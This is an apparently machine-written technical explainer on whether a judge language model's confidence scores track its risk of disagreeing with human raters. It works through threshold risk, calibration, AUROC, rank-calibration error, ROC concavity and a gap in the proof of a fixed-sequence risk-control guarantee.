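# Whether a language model's confidence tracks its risk of disagreeing with humans

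## Judge models, confidence scores and agreement with humans

A judge model is a language model that evaluates other language models' output in place of a human rater. Developers use judge models to compare new systems, rank models on leaderboards and produce preference labels for training other models. Some of their verdicts differ from those people would have given. A common safeguard is to attach a confidence score to each verdict and keep only those with high scores. This helps only if people disagree less often with the high-scoring verdicts than with the rest.

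Cost is the main reason for using a judge model. Human labelling costs about 0.22 US cents per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and covers about 260 tokens a minute, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). At those rates, a person needs three minutes and 1.76 dollars to compare two answers of 400 tokens each, and a million such comparisons would take about 51,000 hours and 1.76 million dollars. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) opens with a job of that size, a million pairs, as an example of when human annotation is impractical. Specialists cost far more, and *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by expert oncologists at up to 500 dollars an hour.

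A judge model can grade a single answer, choose the better of two, or rank a longer list. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback as uses for comparing two answers. Jung and colleagues developed their confidence thresholds for such pairs, which are also the easiest case to follow in detail.

### From prompt to verdict

Jung and colleagues print a comparison from TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with summaries. The writer of the post has just turned 18, earns about $12,000 a year, and asks which secured credit card is best for building a credit history. Summary A describes an 18-year-old who wants a secured card and does not worry about the limit. Summary B mentions the father's advice and the option of a store card, and ends by asking for the best route.

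The judge model receives a prompt with the source text, the two candidates and an instruction. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use a widely copied wording for chatbot answers. They instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' length and order. The model should reply with only a label, A or B, which is the pairwise verdict. Badshah and colleagues removed the usual request for an explanation so that the label comes first in the reply, where they can read its probability.

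Several people read the same two summaries and each picks one. The human majority label is the option most of them pick. For the credit-card post it was A, with an agreement rate of 0.6, as when three of five annotators choose A. The label doesn't record this split. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explicitly make the same simplification. They treat the human evaluation as ground truth and assume that raters either agree or settle their disagreements by a protocol fixed beforehand. Some datasets have only one annotation per item, so the "majority" label is one person's choice.

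The judge model in this example, a small open model named Mistral-7B, also chose A, so its verdict matches the human label. The verdict on a single item with a fixed label either matches or doesn't. Human-disagreement risk, the probability that the verdict differs from the human label, becomes informative for a group of items, such as all those with a similar confidence score.

### How an evaluator obtains a confidence score

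The most direct way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a phrase such as "61%" or "medium confidence". They called the result verbalized probability; "stated confidence" is a plainer name. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used prompts instead of training. In some prompts they request an answer and a probability together, and in others they request the probability in a second turn, after the model has answered. They also have the model pick a phrase from a list that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", then convert the phrase into a number using a survey of 123 people. For judge models, Badshah and colleagues add a sentence to the judging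 prompt requesting a confidence score between 0.0, a total guess, and 1.0, absolute certainty, and use the number in the reply.

Token probability needs no extra question. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a raw value, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns these values into probabilities. Badshah and colleagues take the logits of "A" and "B" at the first position of the reply, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and compute

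$$p(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}$$

where z_A and z_B are the two logits. With logits of 4.2 for A and 2.0 for B, p(A) comes to about 0.90. The verdict is A and the confidence score is 0.90. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the chosen label never scores below 0.5.

This requires access to the probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. Tian and colleagues worked around the problem by asking each question ten times and estimating the probabilities from the answers. The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the same answer has a different token probability after a bare question than after a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence. Two evaluators who use the same judge model and threshold may therefore accept different items if their prompts differ.

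Jung and colleagues designed another score, Simulated Annotators, on the pattern of human annotation studies. People who run such studies collect several opinions on each item and rely on the result when the raters largely agree. To imitate this, the evaluator collects K labelled comparisons from each of N human annotators and runs the judge model N times on the new item. The prompt for each run shows the K examples of one annotator and asks the model to predict that annotator's choice. (The prompt in *SCOPE* asks which answer is better, which is a slightly different question.) Every run yields a token probability for each option, and the confidence score is the largest average:

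$$c(x) = \max_{y} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x;\, E_j)$$

Here x is the new item, y is an option, E_j stands for the K labelled examples from annotator j, and p is the judge model's token probability. The option with the largest average is also the verdict.

If N = 3 and the three runs give option A probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.35, the average is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, so the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.70. The third annotator's examples moved the model towards B, which lowered the confidence. If the third run had given A a probability of 0.85 instead, the confidence would have been 0.87.

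Jung and colleagues typically keep both K and N at five or below. Where a dataset has only one label per example, they use that label and give each simulated annotator a different set of example items. Badshah and colleagues instead use the share of runs that vote for the winning option, ignoring how strongly each run leans. In the case above, two votes out of three give 0.67, close to the average. But if three runs give A probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.52, the average is 0.56, while the vote share is 1.00 because all three vote for A. A threshold of 0.90 for "Simulated Annotators" can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

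### Which scores are self-reports

Strictly speaking, only stated confidence is a self-report. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) likewise distinguishes the model's "self-reported numerical judgment" from answer-token probabilities or repeated selections. Other papers make much the same distinction in different words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) separates explicit confidence, which the model states, from implicit confidence, which researchers recover from token probabilities. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses the terms "black-box" and "white-box".

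The line between stated confidence and token probability is not perfectly sharp, because a score can use both. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a variant in which the model states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers average over the digits, weighting each by its token probability. Each digit stands for the midpoint of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95 and 8 as 0.85. A model that puts probability 0.7 on the digit 9 and 0.3 on 8 gets a score of 0.92.

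Researchers nonetheless compare all these scores side by side, because a threshold rule only checks whether a number is high enough, regardless of where it came from, and because they can grade every score against the same labels. But the scores describe different things. Stated confidence is text the model generates about its verdict. Token probability measures how strongly the model favours one label under one particular prompt. Simulated Annotators measures how well that preference holds when the examples change. Human-disagreement risk is a fact about people, so researchers have to measure whether any of the three scores tracks it.

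### Accepting, abstaining and passing on

Suppose the evaluator accepts a verdict only if its confidence score is at least a threshold, written λ, which she has set at 0.90. If the verdict on the credit-card summaries has a score of 0.93, she accepts it. If the score is 0.84, she abstains, meaning she does not count the judge model's verdict on this item. Coverage is the share of items on which she accepts a verdict, so if 620 out of 1,000 comparisons reach the threshold, coverage is 62%. Raising the threshold either lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged.

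She can choose the threshold λ carefully by using a calibration set, a sample of items with human labels as well as the judge model's verdicts and scores. She can then count how often the verdict and label differ at each candidate threshold. Setting λ to 0.90 to get 90% agreement with people is easier, but it assumes that a score of 0.90 corresponds to 90% agreement.

She also chooses two tolerances. The target risk α is the highest rate of disagreement she allows among accepted verdicts. The error level δ is the probability she allows of getting a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above α. This can happen because the calibration set is a random sample, and an unlucky sample can make a bad threshold look good. In an experiment on TL;DR, Jung and colleagues use 500 calibration items and set both α and δ to 0.10. If the method works as intended, at most one calibration set in ten leads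 to a threshold with a disagreement rate above 10% among accepted verdicts.

When a judge model abstains, someone has to decide what to do with the item. The procedure in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web, runs the judge again, and flags the item for human review if the uncertainty remains. A cascade instead sends the item to a stronger judge model. Jung and colleagues start with Mistral-7B because it is cheap, then use GPT-3.5-turbo and finally GPT-4-turbo, both from OpenAI. They set a separate confidence threshold for each judge, using the calibration items that the earlier judges abstained on. The first judge whose confidence score meets its threshold gives the verdict, and if none does, the cascade abstains. The credit-card summaries went no further than Mistral-7B.

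### Does a higher score mean less disagreement?

These methods all depend on the order of the scores. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) both identify the assumption that verdicts with higher confidence carry a lower risk of human disagreement, and call it monotonicity. This is a weaker assumption than that the scores are accurate. If people agree with 85% of the verdicts that score 0.97 and 75% of those that score 0.90, both scores are too high, but their order is right, so a threshold can still select the verdicts that people are more likely to agree with.

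Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 comparisons and sets a confidence threshold of 0.90. She accepts 1,200 verdicts, and 120 of them (10%) differ from what people would say. The verdicts will feed a leaderboard, and Badshah and colleagues warn that even a small, systematic rate of wrong decisions can distort a ranking. To be safer, she raises the threshold to 0.97. That leaves 500 accepted verdicts, and she now has to pay for human labels on the 700 she no longer accepts or do without them.

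Whether the disagreement rate falls depends on how many of the 120 disagreements were among the 700 verdicts she gave up. If 84 were, 36 remain among the 500 she kept, and the rate has fallen to 7.2%. If only 56 were, 64 remain and the rate has risen to 12.8%, so she has paid for 700 human labels and ended up with a worse set of accepted verdicts. She cannot tell which case she is in without human labels on the verdicts she kept, because all 500 score at least 0.97 in both cases.

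## What the monotonicity assumption says

The assumption that more confident verdicts carry less risk can mean that risk falls as the confidence score rises, or that the risk among all verdicts above a threshold falls as the threshold rises. Papers on judge models switch between these two meanings, but a score can satisfy the second without satisfying the first.

### Risk at a score and risk above a threshold

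Pointwise risk, r(c), is the human-disagreement risk among verdicts whose confidence is exactly c. Threshold risk, R(λ), is the risk among all verdicts whose confidence is at least λ:

$$r(c) = P(\text{verdict} \neq \text{human label} \mid \text{confidence} = c)$$

$$R(\lambda) = P(\text{verdict} \neq \text{human label} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda)$$

An evaluator who accepts verdicts from 0.90 upwards takes on the risk R(0.90). The value r(0.90) describes only the verdicts that barely got in.

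Threshold risk is an average of pointwise risk over the accepted verdicts. If f(c) is the density of the confidence scores (how thickly verdicts lie around the score c) and S(λ) is the coverage at threshold λ, then

$$R(\lambda) = \frac{1}{S(\lambda)} \int_{\lambda}^{1} r(c)\, f(c)\, dc$$

so each score counts in proportion to the number of verdicts that have it.

An invented set of 1,000 comparisons illustrates the difference. The last column gives the threshold risk for an evaluator who sets λ at the lower edge of the band.

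| Confidence | Items | Disagreements | Risk within the band | Threshold risk from its lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 300 | 105 | 35% | 18.9% (189 of 1,000) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 45 | 15% | 12% (84 of 700) |
| 0.9 to 0.97 | 250 | 15 | 6% | 9.75% (39 of 400) |
| 0.97 and above | 150 | 24 | 16% | 16% (24 of 150) |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly halves the risk. Raising it again, to 0.97, increases the risk to 16%, which is higher than at 0.7. It also discards 250 verdicts, only 15 of which people disputed. High risk in the top confidence band could come from a bias that the judge model applies with full confidence, such as strongly favoring longer answers.

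### When a higher threshold raises the risk

The condition for this kind of reversal follows from the formula for R(λ). Moving the threshold up slightly removes verdicts with density f(λ) from the accepted set, and removes disagreements with density r(λ)f(λ). The quotient rule then gives

$$R'(\lambda) = \frac{f(\lambda)}{S(\lambda)} \bigl( R(\lambda) - r(\lambda) \bigr)$$

The fraction in front is never negative, so the sign depends on the bracket. Threshold risk does not rise with λ if and only if r(λ) is at least R(λ) wherever there are verdicts to remove, which means the items at the threshold must be at least as risky as the average accepted item. As with any average, removing an item lowers the risk only if that item was above the average.

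Confidence scores often come in lumps, particularly when the model states them as round numbers, and then a version without derivatives is handier. Suppose that a share w of the accepted verdicts drops out when the threshold goes up, and that the risk among them is r_b. Then

$$R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}} = \frac{w}{1-w} \bigl( R_{\text{old}} - r_b \bigr)$$

In the example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes 300 of 700 verdicts, so the factor is 0.75. The removed band has a risk of 15%, above the average of 12%, so threshold risk falls by 2.25 points. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.97 removes 250 of 400 verdicts, so the factor is 1.67. That band has a risk of 6%, below the average of 9.75%, so threshold risk rises by 6.25 points. The factor grows with the share removed, so discarding a given number of good verdicts raises the risk more when few verdicts are left.

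If r(c) never rises with c, then R(λ) never rises with λ. Items above the threshold are at most as risky as items at the threshold, so the average R(λ) cannot exceed r(λ).

The converse is false, because threshold risk can fall at every step even when the risk within the bands does not. If the same four bands had 105, 30, 30 and 6 disagreements, the risk within them would be 35%, 10%, 12% and 4%, which rises from the second band to the third. Threshold risk would still fall, from 17.1% to 9.4%, 9% and 4%. The 150 verdicts in the top band bring the average risk at confidence above 0.9 down to 9%, which is less than the second band's 10%.

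If pointwise risk climbs along the last stretch up to the highest score, there are no higher scores with lower risk to offset the climb. R(λ) is then greater than r(λ) all along that stretch, and every further increase of the threshold raises R(λ). A threshold rule can therefore work despite some disorder in the lower and middle scores, but not at the top, which is where an evaluator ends up when she raises the threshold for safety.

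### Calibration requires more than the right order

A confidence score is calibrated if it equals the rate of agreement, so that r(c) = 1 − c. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard computation, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size.

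If a model is perfectly calibrated, its risk of disagreeing with humans at confidence c is 1 − c. This risk falls as c rises, so the monotonicity assumption holds. The assumption doesn't require calibration, because confidence scores that are all too high can still be in the right order.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that, for labels that are either right or wrong, a score whose pointwise risk falls strictly as the score rises has exactly one strictly monotone rescaling that makes it calibrated. Calibration is then a matter of getting the order right and afterwards the scale. A strictly increasing rescaling can fix only the scale, because it preserves the order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) reach a compatible result in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, where they compare classifiers that abstain with an oracle that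 accepts examples exactly in order of correctness. They find that monotone recalibration does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the ranking.

Approximate calibration does not guarantee the order. If the average confidence in each of the four bands is the band's midpoint, the gaps are 5, 5, 0.5 and 14.5 points, and the ECE is 0.053. This is below the lowest ECE that Jung and colleagues report for any of their three judge models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, which is 0.058. But the large gap is in the smallest band, and that band reverses the order. Huang and colleagues also prove that no general relation holds between calibration error and their own measure of ordering error, described below. For any two values above zero and up to one half, some score has the first as its calibration error and the second as its ordering error.

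Calibration can also be worthless for selection. A judge model that gave a score of 0.811 to every verdict in the four-band example would be perfectly calibrated, because people agree with 81.1% of them, and no threshold could separate one verdict from another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats calibration and discrimination, the power to tell right answers from wrong ones, as distinct parts of what makes confidence useful. (The same paper has a requirement named "entailment monotonicity", which is unrelated. It demands that a model be at least as confident in an answer as in any other answer that logically entails it.)

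### The assumption does not require perfect separation

The papers on judge models state the assumption in ways that are not equivalent. Jung and colleagues call the risk near-monotonic and say it tends to increase as λ decreases, which is a claim about R(λ). Li and colleagues state the assumption for individual instances, which is closer to r(c), but then measure it on a curve of thresholds. Jin and colleagues use both wordings and add a much stronger one. In their section on ranking error, the ideal is that every item on which the judge agrees with people has higher confidence than every item on which it disagrees. They treat this as the same assumption that Jung and colleagues make.

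It amounts to perfect separation. In the four-band example, the 189 disagreements would have to occupy the 189 lowest scores. Pointwise risk would be 100% up to some score and zero beyond it, and an evaluator could accept the other 811 verdicts without any disagreements. Perfect separation implies that r(c) never rises, which implies that R(λ) never rises, but neither implication holds in reverse.

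The word "monotone" may cause part of the confusion. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) calls a score a perfect monotone predictor if the outcome itself is a nondecreasing function of the score. For a yes-or-no outcome such as agreement, that means perfect separation, with every agreement scoring higher than every disagreement. A threshold rule assumes only that the average outcome, either at each score or above it, is nondecreasing. Label noise, which Rabanser and Papernot count among the causes of the gap to their oracle, rules out perfect separation in most real data, but the averages can still be nondecreasing.

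The standard measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a judge model, it is the probability that a randomly chosen item on which the model agrees with humans has higher confidence than a randomly chosen item on which it disagrees, with ties counting as one half. AUROC is 1 when confidence separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 when confidence carries no information about agreement.

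A score can satisfy the assumption everywhere and still have an AUROC close to 0.5. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, with 200 in each of five score bands from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0, and the bands contain 48, 44, 40, 36 and 32 disagreements. Pointwise risk falls steadily from 24% to 16%, and threshold risk falls from 20% to 16%. The 800 agreed items and 200 disagreed items form 160,000 pairs, and the agreed item has the higher score in 88,000 of them (counting each tie as half), so the AUROC is 0.55. Raising the threshold never increases the risk in this example, but the assumption doesn't guarantee how far the risk will fall. The lowest it reaches here is 16%, so an evaluator who wants at most 10% disagreement has no threshold to choose.

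### What the common measures show

The table gives seven measures for the four bands, of which the top one is out of order, and for the five bands, which are all in order but differ only slightly. The calculations use each band's midpoint as its average confidence and assume that scores within a band carry no further information.

| Measure | Four bands, top out of order | Five bands, all in order |
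|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0.106 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Item ranking loss (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Share of band pairs out of order | 0.33 | 0 |
| Curve ranking loss, thresholds at band edges | 0.33 | 0 |
| Rank-calibration error | 0.165 | 0 |
| Concave ROC curve | no | yes |

The first three measures favour the four-band score. This has some justification, because at a threshold of 0.9 its risk is 9.75%, lower than the five-band score reaches at any threshold. Only the other four measures show that part of the four-band score is in the wrong order.

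A reliability plot shows r(c) most directly. It gives the rate of agreement in each confidence bin, and the assumption about pointwise risk holds if the bars never drop from left to right. Whether the plot shows the reversal depends on the bins. A common choice is ten equal bins between 0 and 1, which puts everything from 0.9 upwards into one bin. The bars for the four-band data are then 65%, 65%, 85%, 85% and 90.25%, so the reversal doesn't appear. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, reduce the plot to a number, the Inverse Pair Ratio, which is the share of pairs of non-empty bins that are out of order. The four bands form six pairs, and the top band has a lower agreement rate than the two bands just below it, so the ratio is 2/6. With ten equal bins, it is zero.

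AUROC and item ranking loss both count pairs of items, where the model agreed with humans on one item and disagreed on the other. Jin and colleagues define item ranking loss as the share of these pairs in which the disagreed item has the higher confidence. Without ties, it is 1 minus the AUROC. Their formula counts a tie as no error, so with ties the loss can be badly misleading. A judge model that gives every verdict a confidence of 0.95 would have an item ranking loss of zero, the best possible value, and an AUROC of 0.5.

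Neither measure is sensitive to the part of the scale where thresholds usually lie. The bottom band contains 105 of the 189 disagreements and dominates the count. Putting the four bands in their true order of risk would raise the AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.69. By the terms proposed in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018), the four-band score has "moderate" strength and the five-band score is "weak". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* argues that AUROC is less useful for deployment than calibration because it measures only ranking. That objection is weaker for a threshold chosen on labelled data, where ranking is what matters, but AUROC averages the ranking over the whole scale.

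*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists a measure specific to high confidence, the share of all incorrect answers whose confidence exceeds a fixed high threshold. In the four-band example, 21% of the disagreements score at least 0.9 and 13% score at least 0.97. The denominator is always all 189 disagreements, so this share can only fall or stay level as the threshold rises, and it can't show the reversal either.

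Curve ranking loss is computed from R(λ) itself. Li and colleagues take a set of evenly spaced thresholds, compute the agreement rate above each, and report the share of threshold pairs in which the higher threshold has the lower agreement rate. At the four band edges, the agreement rates are 81.1%, 88%, 90.25% and 84%. The threshold of 0.97 has a lower agreement rate than both 0.7 and 0.9, so the loss is 2/6. The loss depends heavily on the choice of thresholds. With twenty thresholds from 0.5 to 0.975, and items spread evenly within each band, 27 of 190 pairs are out of order and the loss is 0.14. If the thresholds stop at 0.9, the loss is zero. Because the loss only counts pairs, a rise in risk from 9.75% to 9.8% between two thresholds counts as much as a rise from 9.75% to 16%.

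### Rank-calibration error

Huang and colleagues wanted a measure that depends on order alone. Many uncertainty measures for language models have no fixed range, so ECE does not apply to them, and many tasks have graded answers, so AUROC requires an arbitrary cutoff between right and wrong. Their rank-calibration error, or RCE, compares two rankings. In the version for confidence scores,

$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_{C} \Bigl| P_{C'}\bigl(a(C') \geq a(C)\bigr) - P_{C'}\bigl(C' \geq C\bigr) \Bigr|$$

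where a(c) is the average correctness at confidence c, C is the confidence of a random item and C' that of another, independent one. For a judge model, a(c) is the agreement rate, 1 − r(c).

The top band of the four-band example is in the top 15% by confidence but only in the top 70% by agreement rate, because the two bands below it have higher agreement rates. The difference is 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.15 for each of the two middle bands and 0 for the bottom one, and the average over all items is 0.165. For comparison, Huang and colleagues obtained 0.038 and 0.151 for two uncertainty measures applied to GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to trivia questions.

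RCE detects the reversal but measures its size poorly, because it uses only ranks. If the risk in the top band were 14% instead of 16%, it would fall below the risk in the band from 0.7 to 0.9, and the RCE would drop from 0.165 to 0.075. But if an evaluator raised the threshold from 0.9 to 0.97, her risk would still rise from 9% to 14%.

A more serious limitation is that RCE doesn't distinguish a continuous score with no information from one whose order is completely backwards. Huang and colleagues point out that a continuous score has an RCE of 1/2 if correctness is the same at every confidence level, and their formula also gives 1/2 for the backwards score. If r(c) is flat, risk never rises with confidence, so the monotonicity assumption holds, and raising the threshold lowers coverage without lowering risk. If the order is backwards, every increase in the threshold raises risk. AUROC distinguishes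 the two cases, since it is 0.5 for the flat score and lower for the backwards one.

The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* lists RCE alongside ECE as a way to assess language models whose outputs are not simply right or wrong. Pairwise verdicts already have binary labels, so one of the two reasons for preferring RCE to AUROC does not apply to them. Huang and colleagues judged correctness with automatic scores rather than human raters, and they acknowledge that they did not analyse the statistical behaviour of their estimate in depth.

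### The shape of the ROC curve

The ROC curve contains more information than the area under it. To draw one for a judge model, an evaluator starts with a threshold so high that it excludes every verdict, then lowers it gradually. At each step, she plots the share of all agreed items she accepts (vertical axis) against the share of all disagreed items she accepts (horizontal axis). The curve runs from the bottom left to the top right.

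Gneiting and Vogel prove that this curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, if and only if the probability of the event never falls as the score rises. When the event is agreement, that probability is 1 − r(c), so a concave ROC curve is equivalent to the assumption about pointwise risk. The proof uses the slope at a given score, which is the ratio of how common that score is among agreed items to how common it is among disagreed ones. This ratio rises and falls with the probability of agreement. They prove the equivalence for continuous scores and for discrete ones, such as bands.

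In the four-band example, the slopes from left to right are 1.22, 3.65, 1.32 and 0.43. The curve is not concave because its first segment, which represents the top band, is flatter than the second. Gneiting and Vogel cite medical statisticians who call it "irrational" to base decisions directly on a variable with a non-concave curve.

The same plot also shows whether the assumption about R(λ) holds and which threshold has the lowest risk. R(λ) depends only on the ratio of the two plotted shares and on how common disagreement is overall. It never rises with the threshold if and only if the line from the origin to the threshold's point on the curve never becomes flatter as the threshold goes up. For the four bands, the slope of this line is 1.00 at a threshold of 0.5, 1.71 at 0.7, 2.16 at 0.9, and 1.22 at 0.97. The risk is therefore lowest at 0.9 and higher at 0.97, which violates the assumption.

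Gneiting and Vogel also describe an algorithm that removes the dents, called pool-adjacent-violators, which merges neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order until none remain. Here it would combine the top two bands into one of 400 items with a risk of 9.75%, which reduces the RCE to zero in this example. Huang and colleagues list isotonic regression, which this algorithm computes, among the methods that cannot improve rank-calibration because they are monotone. That is true of strictly increasing rescalings, but not of merging, which creates ties. After the merge, the evaluator can no longer set a threshold at 0.97, and the 24 disagreements in the old top band are still among her accepted verdicts.

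A curve drawn from data can have a dent even when the assumption holds, because chance can put neighbouring scores in the wrong order. Gneiting and Vogel note that empirical ROC curves are typically not concave. In the four-band example, the top band has 150 items, so its 16% has a standard error of about 3 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between it and the 6% in the band below. With only 15 items in the top band, the standard error would be over 9 points, and the same percentages would be weak evidence against the assumption.

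## What statistical guarantees need from the ordering

Jung and colleagues' method chooses a confidence threshold with a guarantee about verdicts that nobody has checked: with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold risk R(λ) is at most α. This guarantee holds for any confidence score, even one whose order is wrong, though a wrong order can leave the evaluator with no threshold at all. Jung and colleagues call the risk "near-monotonic" and write that this allows them to use their test, which wrongly suggests that the guarantee depends on the order. Some other search rules, including small changes to this one, do break the guarantee.

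### The theorem, step by step

The evaluator draws a calibration set at random from the same population as the new items. For a candidate threshold λ, the evaluator counts the n(λ) calibration items with confidence of at least λ and the k(λ) disagreements among them. The empirical risk is k(λ)/n(λ). In the four-band example from the previous section, the threshold 0.9 accepts 400 items with 39 disagreements, so the empirical risk is 9.75%.

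That figure could be low by luck, so Jung and colleagues replace it with an upper confidence bound:

$$\hat{R}^+(\lambda) = \sup \bigl\{ R : P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n(\lambda), R) \leq k(\lambda)\bigr) \geq \delta \bigr\}$$

Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n items when each is a disagreement with probability R. The bound is the highest true risk at which the probability of a count as low as the observed one is at least δ. For 39 disagreements in 400 items and δ = 0.1, the bound is 11.9%. If the true risk were any higher, the probability of 39 or fewer disagreements would be below 10%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation.

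For a threshold fixed in advance, the bound falls below the true risk with probability at most δ, because this happens only when k(λ) is in the lowest part of its distribution, which has total probability at most δ.

The evaluator then searches from the top down. She begins at a very high threshold (Jung and colleagues suggest 0.999), computes the bound, and moves to a lower threshold as long as the bound stays at or below α. The formula for the chosen threshold is

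$$\hat{\lambda} = \inf \bigl\{ \lambda : \hat{R}^+(\lambda') \leq \alpha \text{ for all } \lambda' \geq \lambda \bigr\}$$

The words "for all" in the formula mean that the search ends at the first failure. The accompanying instruction to stop at "the last time" the bound is below α could also mean choosing the lowest threshold that passes, even if higher thresholds fail.

Theorem 1 in the paper is the claim that R(λ̂) ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. It covers the accepted verdicts as a group, not any single verdict.

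### A missing step in the proof

In their appendix, Jung and colleagues prove that the bound holds for a fixed λ. They then note that the bound at λ̂ is at most α by construction, and conclude that R(λ̂) is at most α with probability 1 − δ. But λ̂ isn't fixed, because the evaluator chose it by searching the same data for thresholds with low bounds. Choosing a threshold this way can make its bound unreliable, even if the bound would be reliable for a threshold named in advance. The anonymous version submitted to ICLR 2025 has the same step.

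The theorem still holds for a preset list of thresholds, and the missing argument is short. Suppose the thresholds are tested in the order λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on. The critical threshold is the first one in the list whose true risk exceeds α. It is unknown, but it depends only on the population and the list, not on the calibration set.

Every threshold before the critical one has a true risk of at most α, so choosing one of them is safe. The search can choose the critical threshold or a later one only if the critical threshold's upper bound is at most α. Since its true risk is above α, the bound would then be below the true risk. For a threshold that the calibration data did not select, the probability of this is at most δ. If no threshold on the list has a true risk above α, every choice is safe.

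This argument doesn't require risk to be monotonic along the list, because it depends only on the first threshold at which risk exceeds α. The thresholds don't have to be in descending order either. An evaluator could test 0.9, then 0.7, then 0.97, as long as she chose that order before seeing the calibration labels.

Jung and colleagues take the procedure from Peter Bauer's *Multiple Testing in Clinical Trials* (1991). Researchers who test several hypotheses normally have to make each test stricter, because each is another chance of a false positive. If they fix the order beforehand and stop at the first failure, they can run every test at the full level δ. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to thresholds and other settings of a predictive model. The hypothesis for each candidate setting is that its risk is above α, and the method doesn't require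 the risk to be monotone.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), whose proof Jung and colleagues say they extend, does use monotonicity. Its search rule has the same form, but its proof relies on a single boundary between safe and unsafe settings. If the chosen setting is unsafe, the search must have passed that boundary, so the risk bound was too low there. With a preset sequence, the first unsafe threshold replaces the boundary, and the proof no longer depends on whether later thresholds are safe.

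### What a wrong order costs

The order of the scores still determines how many verdicts the evaluator can accept. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons in the four-band example are her calibration set, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1.

| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed risk | Upper bound | At most 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 150 | 24 | 16% | 20.5% | no |
| 0.9 | 400 | 39 | 9.75% | 11.9% | yes |
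| 0.7 | 700 | 84 | 12% | 13.7% | yes |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 189 | 18.9% | 20.6% | no |

The search starts at 0.97, fails immediately and certifies no threshold, so the guarantee holds but is of no use to her. A threshold of 0.7 would have passed, with 70% coverage.

If the true risk at 0.97 is 16%, that threshold is unsafe and the test is right to reject it. Since 0.97 comes first on the list, it is then also the critical threshold. On another calibration set with 150 items in the top band, it would pass only with 16 or fewer disagreements, which has a probability of about 4%. In the other 96% of cases, she would again end up with no usable threshold.

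She can protect herself in several ways, provided she chooses one before looking at the calibration labels. If she puts 0.9 first on the list, the search passes 0.9 and 0.7, fails at 0.5, and certifies 0.7. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points that share the error level. With starts at 0.97 and 0.9 and an error level of 0.05 for each, the search from 0.97 fails, but the search from 0.9 again certifies 0.7, where the bound is now 14.2%.

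The Bonferroni correction does not use the order. It tests each of the m thresholds at the level δ/m, and she may use any that passes. With four thresholds, the level is 0.025, the bound at 0.7 is 14.6%, and she gets her 70% coverage. Jung and colleagues decided against this correction because it may be too conservative when there are many thresholds. In this example, 0.7 would pass only with seven or fewer thresholds on the list. Fixed-sequence testing lets her test each threshold at the full level δ, however many there are, but it relies on the order being roughly right. If the top of the scale is out of order, the first test can fail and leave her with no threshold to use.

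### Too few items at the top

A search can also fail at the first threshold when the order is perfect. With no disagreements at all among n accepted items, the upper bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is at most α only if

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln (1 - \alpha)}$$

For δ = 0.1, this comes to 15 items at α = 0.15, 22 at α = 0.10 and 45 at α = 0.05. A single disagreement raises the first two numbers to 25 and 38.

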